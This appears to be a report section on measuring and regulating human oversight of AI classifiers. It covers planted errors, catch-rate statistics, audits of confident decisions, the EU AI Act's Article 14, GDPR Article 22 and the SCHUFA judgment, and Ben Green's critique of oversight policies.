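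An organisation can test how long its reviewers stay accurate by planting errors at random times in their sessions. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors in the first hour and 55 of 100 in the fourth, the difference is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and shorter sessions are worth trying.

Shorter review sessions require more staff. At two minutes per case, 1,000 deferred cases take about 33 hours. Five people could do that in a day if each reviewed for seven hours, but it would take nine if each stopped after four. Making people wait before they answer is cheaper, but it did not reduce the effect of rarity in the search experiments.

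Managers can also undo any limit by rewarding speed. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because performance targets favoured the number issued over their accuracy.

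### Auditing the decisions that nobody reviewed

None of the measures described so far can correct errors the classifier makes with high confidence. To estimate how many there are, an organisation has to have someone carefully examine a random sample of the cases the classifier decided alone, preferably with better evidence and without seeing the classifier's label.

In the earlier example, the classifier decided 9,000 cases alone and got 200 wrong. An audit of 300 of those cases would find about seven errors, but the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.7 per cent, or about 100 to 430 errors in total. If the ambiguous band holds another 300 errors, the classifier's reach is somewhere between 41 and 75 per cent, a range too wide to be very useful. Auditing 1,000 cases would narrow it to about 50 to 70 per cent. Even if an audit of 300 found no errors, the true rate could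 still be as high as 1 per cent, or 90 wrong decisions.

The EDPS points out that sampling finds mistakes only after they have taken effect, and doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled. It recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. This finds errors efficiently, but it can miss errors the system made with high confidence. A fixed share of the audit should therefore go to randomly chosen high-confidence decisions, even though most of these reviews will find no errors.

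### Why a low override rate proves little

Many organisations know how often their reviewers overturn a label, and some treat this as a measure of how carefully the reviewers work. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts that this high rate may reflect justified trust, but says it raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement is.

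The figure can't settle the matter. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong, $k$ the catch rate and $q$ the share of right labels that the reviewer overturns. Then

$$\text{override rate} = ek + (1-e)q.$$

One number on the left has to account for three unknowns on the right. Here are three invented offices that each overturn 50 labels in 1,000:

| Office | Wrong labels at the start | Corrected | Right labels overturned | Wrong labels at the end |
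|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good labels, careful review | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor labels, careless review | 250 | 40 | 10 | 220 |
| Overturning labels at random | 100 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

A manager can't tell these offices apart by the override rate alone, and setting a target for that rate may produce an office like the third.

Planted errors give a direct estimate of the catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100. The estimate is 60 per cent, but another 100 cases would give a somewhat different number. For a proportion $\hat{k}$ measured on $n$ cases, a standard 95 per cent interval (the Wilson interval) is

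$$\frac{\hat{k} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{k}(1-\hat{k})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $\hat{k} = 0.6$ and $n = 100$, the interval runs from about 50 to 69 per cent. With only 20 planted errors and 12 caught, it would run from 39 to 78 per cent, and with 400 planted errors, from 55 to 65. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but showing the same 20 images to five reviewers gives less information than showing them 100 different images.

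An organisation can also estimate the catch rate from real cases, which avoids the problem of unrealistic plants. Suppose reviewers overturned 100 of 1,000 labels and accepted 900. Experts re-examine all 100 overturned labels and find that 80 were indeed wrong. They also re-examine 300 of the accepted labels, chosen at random, and find 30 wrong, which suggests about 90 among all 900. The catch rate is then

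$$\frac{80}{80 + 90} \approx 47\text{ per cent},$$

with a range of about 39 to 56 per cent from the sampling alone. The step that organisations are most likely to skip is re-examining accepted labels, and without it they have no idea how many errors the reviewers missed. This method needs experts who can find out the truth, and if they make the same mistakes as the reviewers, the estimate will be too high.

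### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These systems include AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work (Annex III), and AI that is part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). The requirements don't cover many of this report's examples, including ordinary content moderation and anything purely military.

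Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The developer must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Awareness is a weak remedy for over-reliance if it only means a warning, because a warning did not prevent it in the Google DeepMind study. A developer could comply with Article 14 more usefully by delaying the label or adding planted cases, but the article doesn't mention either.

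The EU AI Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face caught on camera. The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* forbids any action on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The recital for this rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, cites the serious consequences of a wrong match.

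In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers accepted 21 per cent of the false matches that had passed a strict threshold and failed to recognise a third of genuine matches. If two people had to confirm each match and their mistakes were independent, both would accept about 4 per cent of the false matches and about 45 per cent of the genuine ones. Requiring two confirmations would therefore miss more genuine matches in order to accept fewer false ones, which seems right when a false match can put someone in jail. The real share of false matches accepted would be higher than 4 per cent, though, because people tend to make some of the same mistakes.

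The word "separately" suggests that each person should do their own check, but the rule still allows a weak one. According to the recital, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. A log showing that two people clicked "confirm" can't show whether the second had seen the first one's answer or looked for other evidence.

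The requirement for two people also has a large exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match can do the most damage in these fields. Article 26 still bars police from using an after-the-fact biometric search as the sole basis for a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

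None of the duties in Article 14 apply yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but a law called the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and delayed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the change as additional time for businesses. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

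### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the GDPR, as it amends only the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

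Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision would therefore still be "solely" automated if an organisation hired someone to sign whatever the software decides.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a low score, and the bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not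 have made a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

The judgment means that Article 22 can still apply when a person makes the final decision. But the court did not set a threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score, and a regulator who looked only at how often people follow the software would face the problem with override rates.

Article 22 also covers the confident decisions of a system that sends only doubtful cases to people. If such a system decides loan applications and defers one in ten, the other nine are automated decisions, however well reviewers handle the tenth. The lender needs one of the exceptions to make them lawfully. Under two of those exceptions, applicants can have a person review a confident decision, which gives the system a second way to catch confident errors. This helps mainly with wrongful refusals, because people wrongly granted a loan usually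 have no reason to complain.

| Measure | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before the label | Not required | Not required |
| Second reviewer | Required for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Not required |
| Planted cases | Not required | Not required |
| Limits on volume or session length | No specific limit | No specific limit |
| Review of confident decisions | No random audit required | On request, under two of the exceptions |
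| Measured catch rate | Not required | Not required |

Regulators could still demand some of this under the general duty in Article 14 to make oversight effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. All three invented offices above could pass a checklist that covers, for example, whether the system has a stop button and whether staff are trained.

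### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide. He concludes that the policies legitimise faulty and controversial software. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have trouble defending, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

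The EDPS agrees with much of this. It warns against using oversight to justify a defective algorithm or treating reviewers as scapegoats, and argues that oversight should be one safeguard among several. But it also thinks oversight can work under the right conditions, and cites four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to override the system, enough information to evaluate its decisions, the freedom to overrule it in practice, and intentions that fit the role.

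These conditions help explain failures. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were officially allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Gaube and colleagues warn that arrangements like this create an illusion of human control, because they make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

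The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. According to the EDPS, people were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving such reviewers more power to overrule the software would not make the decisions fairer.

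Meeting all four conditions still doesn't guarantee that a reviewer catches errors. The dermatologists had decades of experience and were free to disagree with the five neural networks. Yet on the images the networks had misdiagnosed, their majority diagnosis was right less than a third of the time. So the conditions do not fully answer Green's objection that people often can't do the job, and somebody has to measure whether they can.

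Green and his critics disagree less on this point than they seem to. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. The EDPS presents a similar proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Laux's principles include a written justification for each system, fixed terms or rotation for overseers, decisions by more than one person, a right to go to court, and publication of the results of any tests of how well the oversight works.

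What organisations would do without the rules remains in dispute. Human review lowers the classifier's error rate from 5 to 3.6 per cent. If an agency would have used the classifier anyway, a rule that requires review prevents 140 errors in every 10,000 cases. If the agency adopted it only because the public believed that reviewers would catch nearly every error, the rule helped cause the remaining 360, though the human decisions it replaced may have been no better. Green's argument is therefore strongest where review makes a controversial tool acceptable, and weaker where organisations would have adopted the tool anyway because of competition or cost.

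Publishing a measured catch rate would help in both situations by showing people how much protection the reviewer provides. But small organisations can't measure one alone. If a school that receives one gun alert a month planted 100 false alerts in a year, these would far outnumber the 12 or so it normally receives, so a vendor or regulator would have to pool results from many schools.
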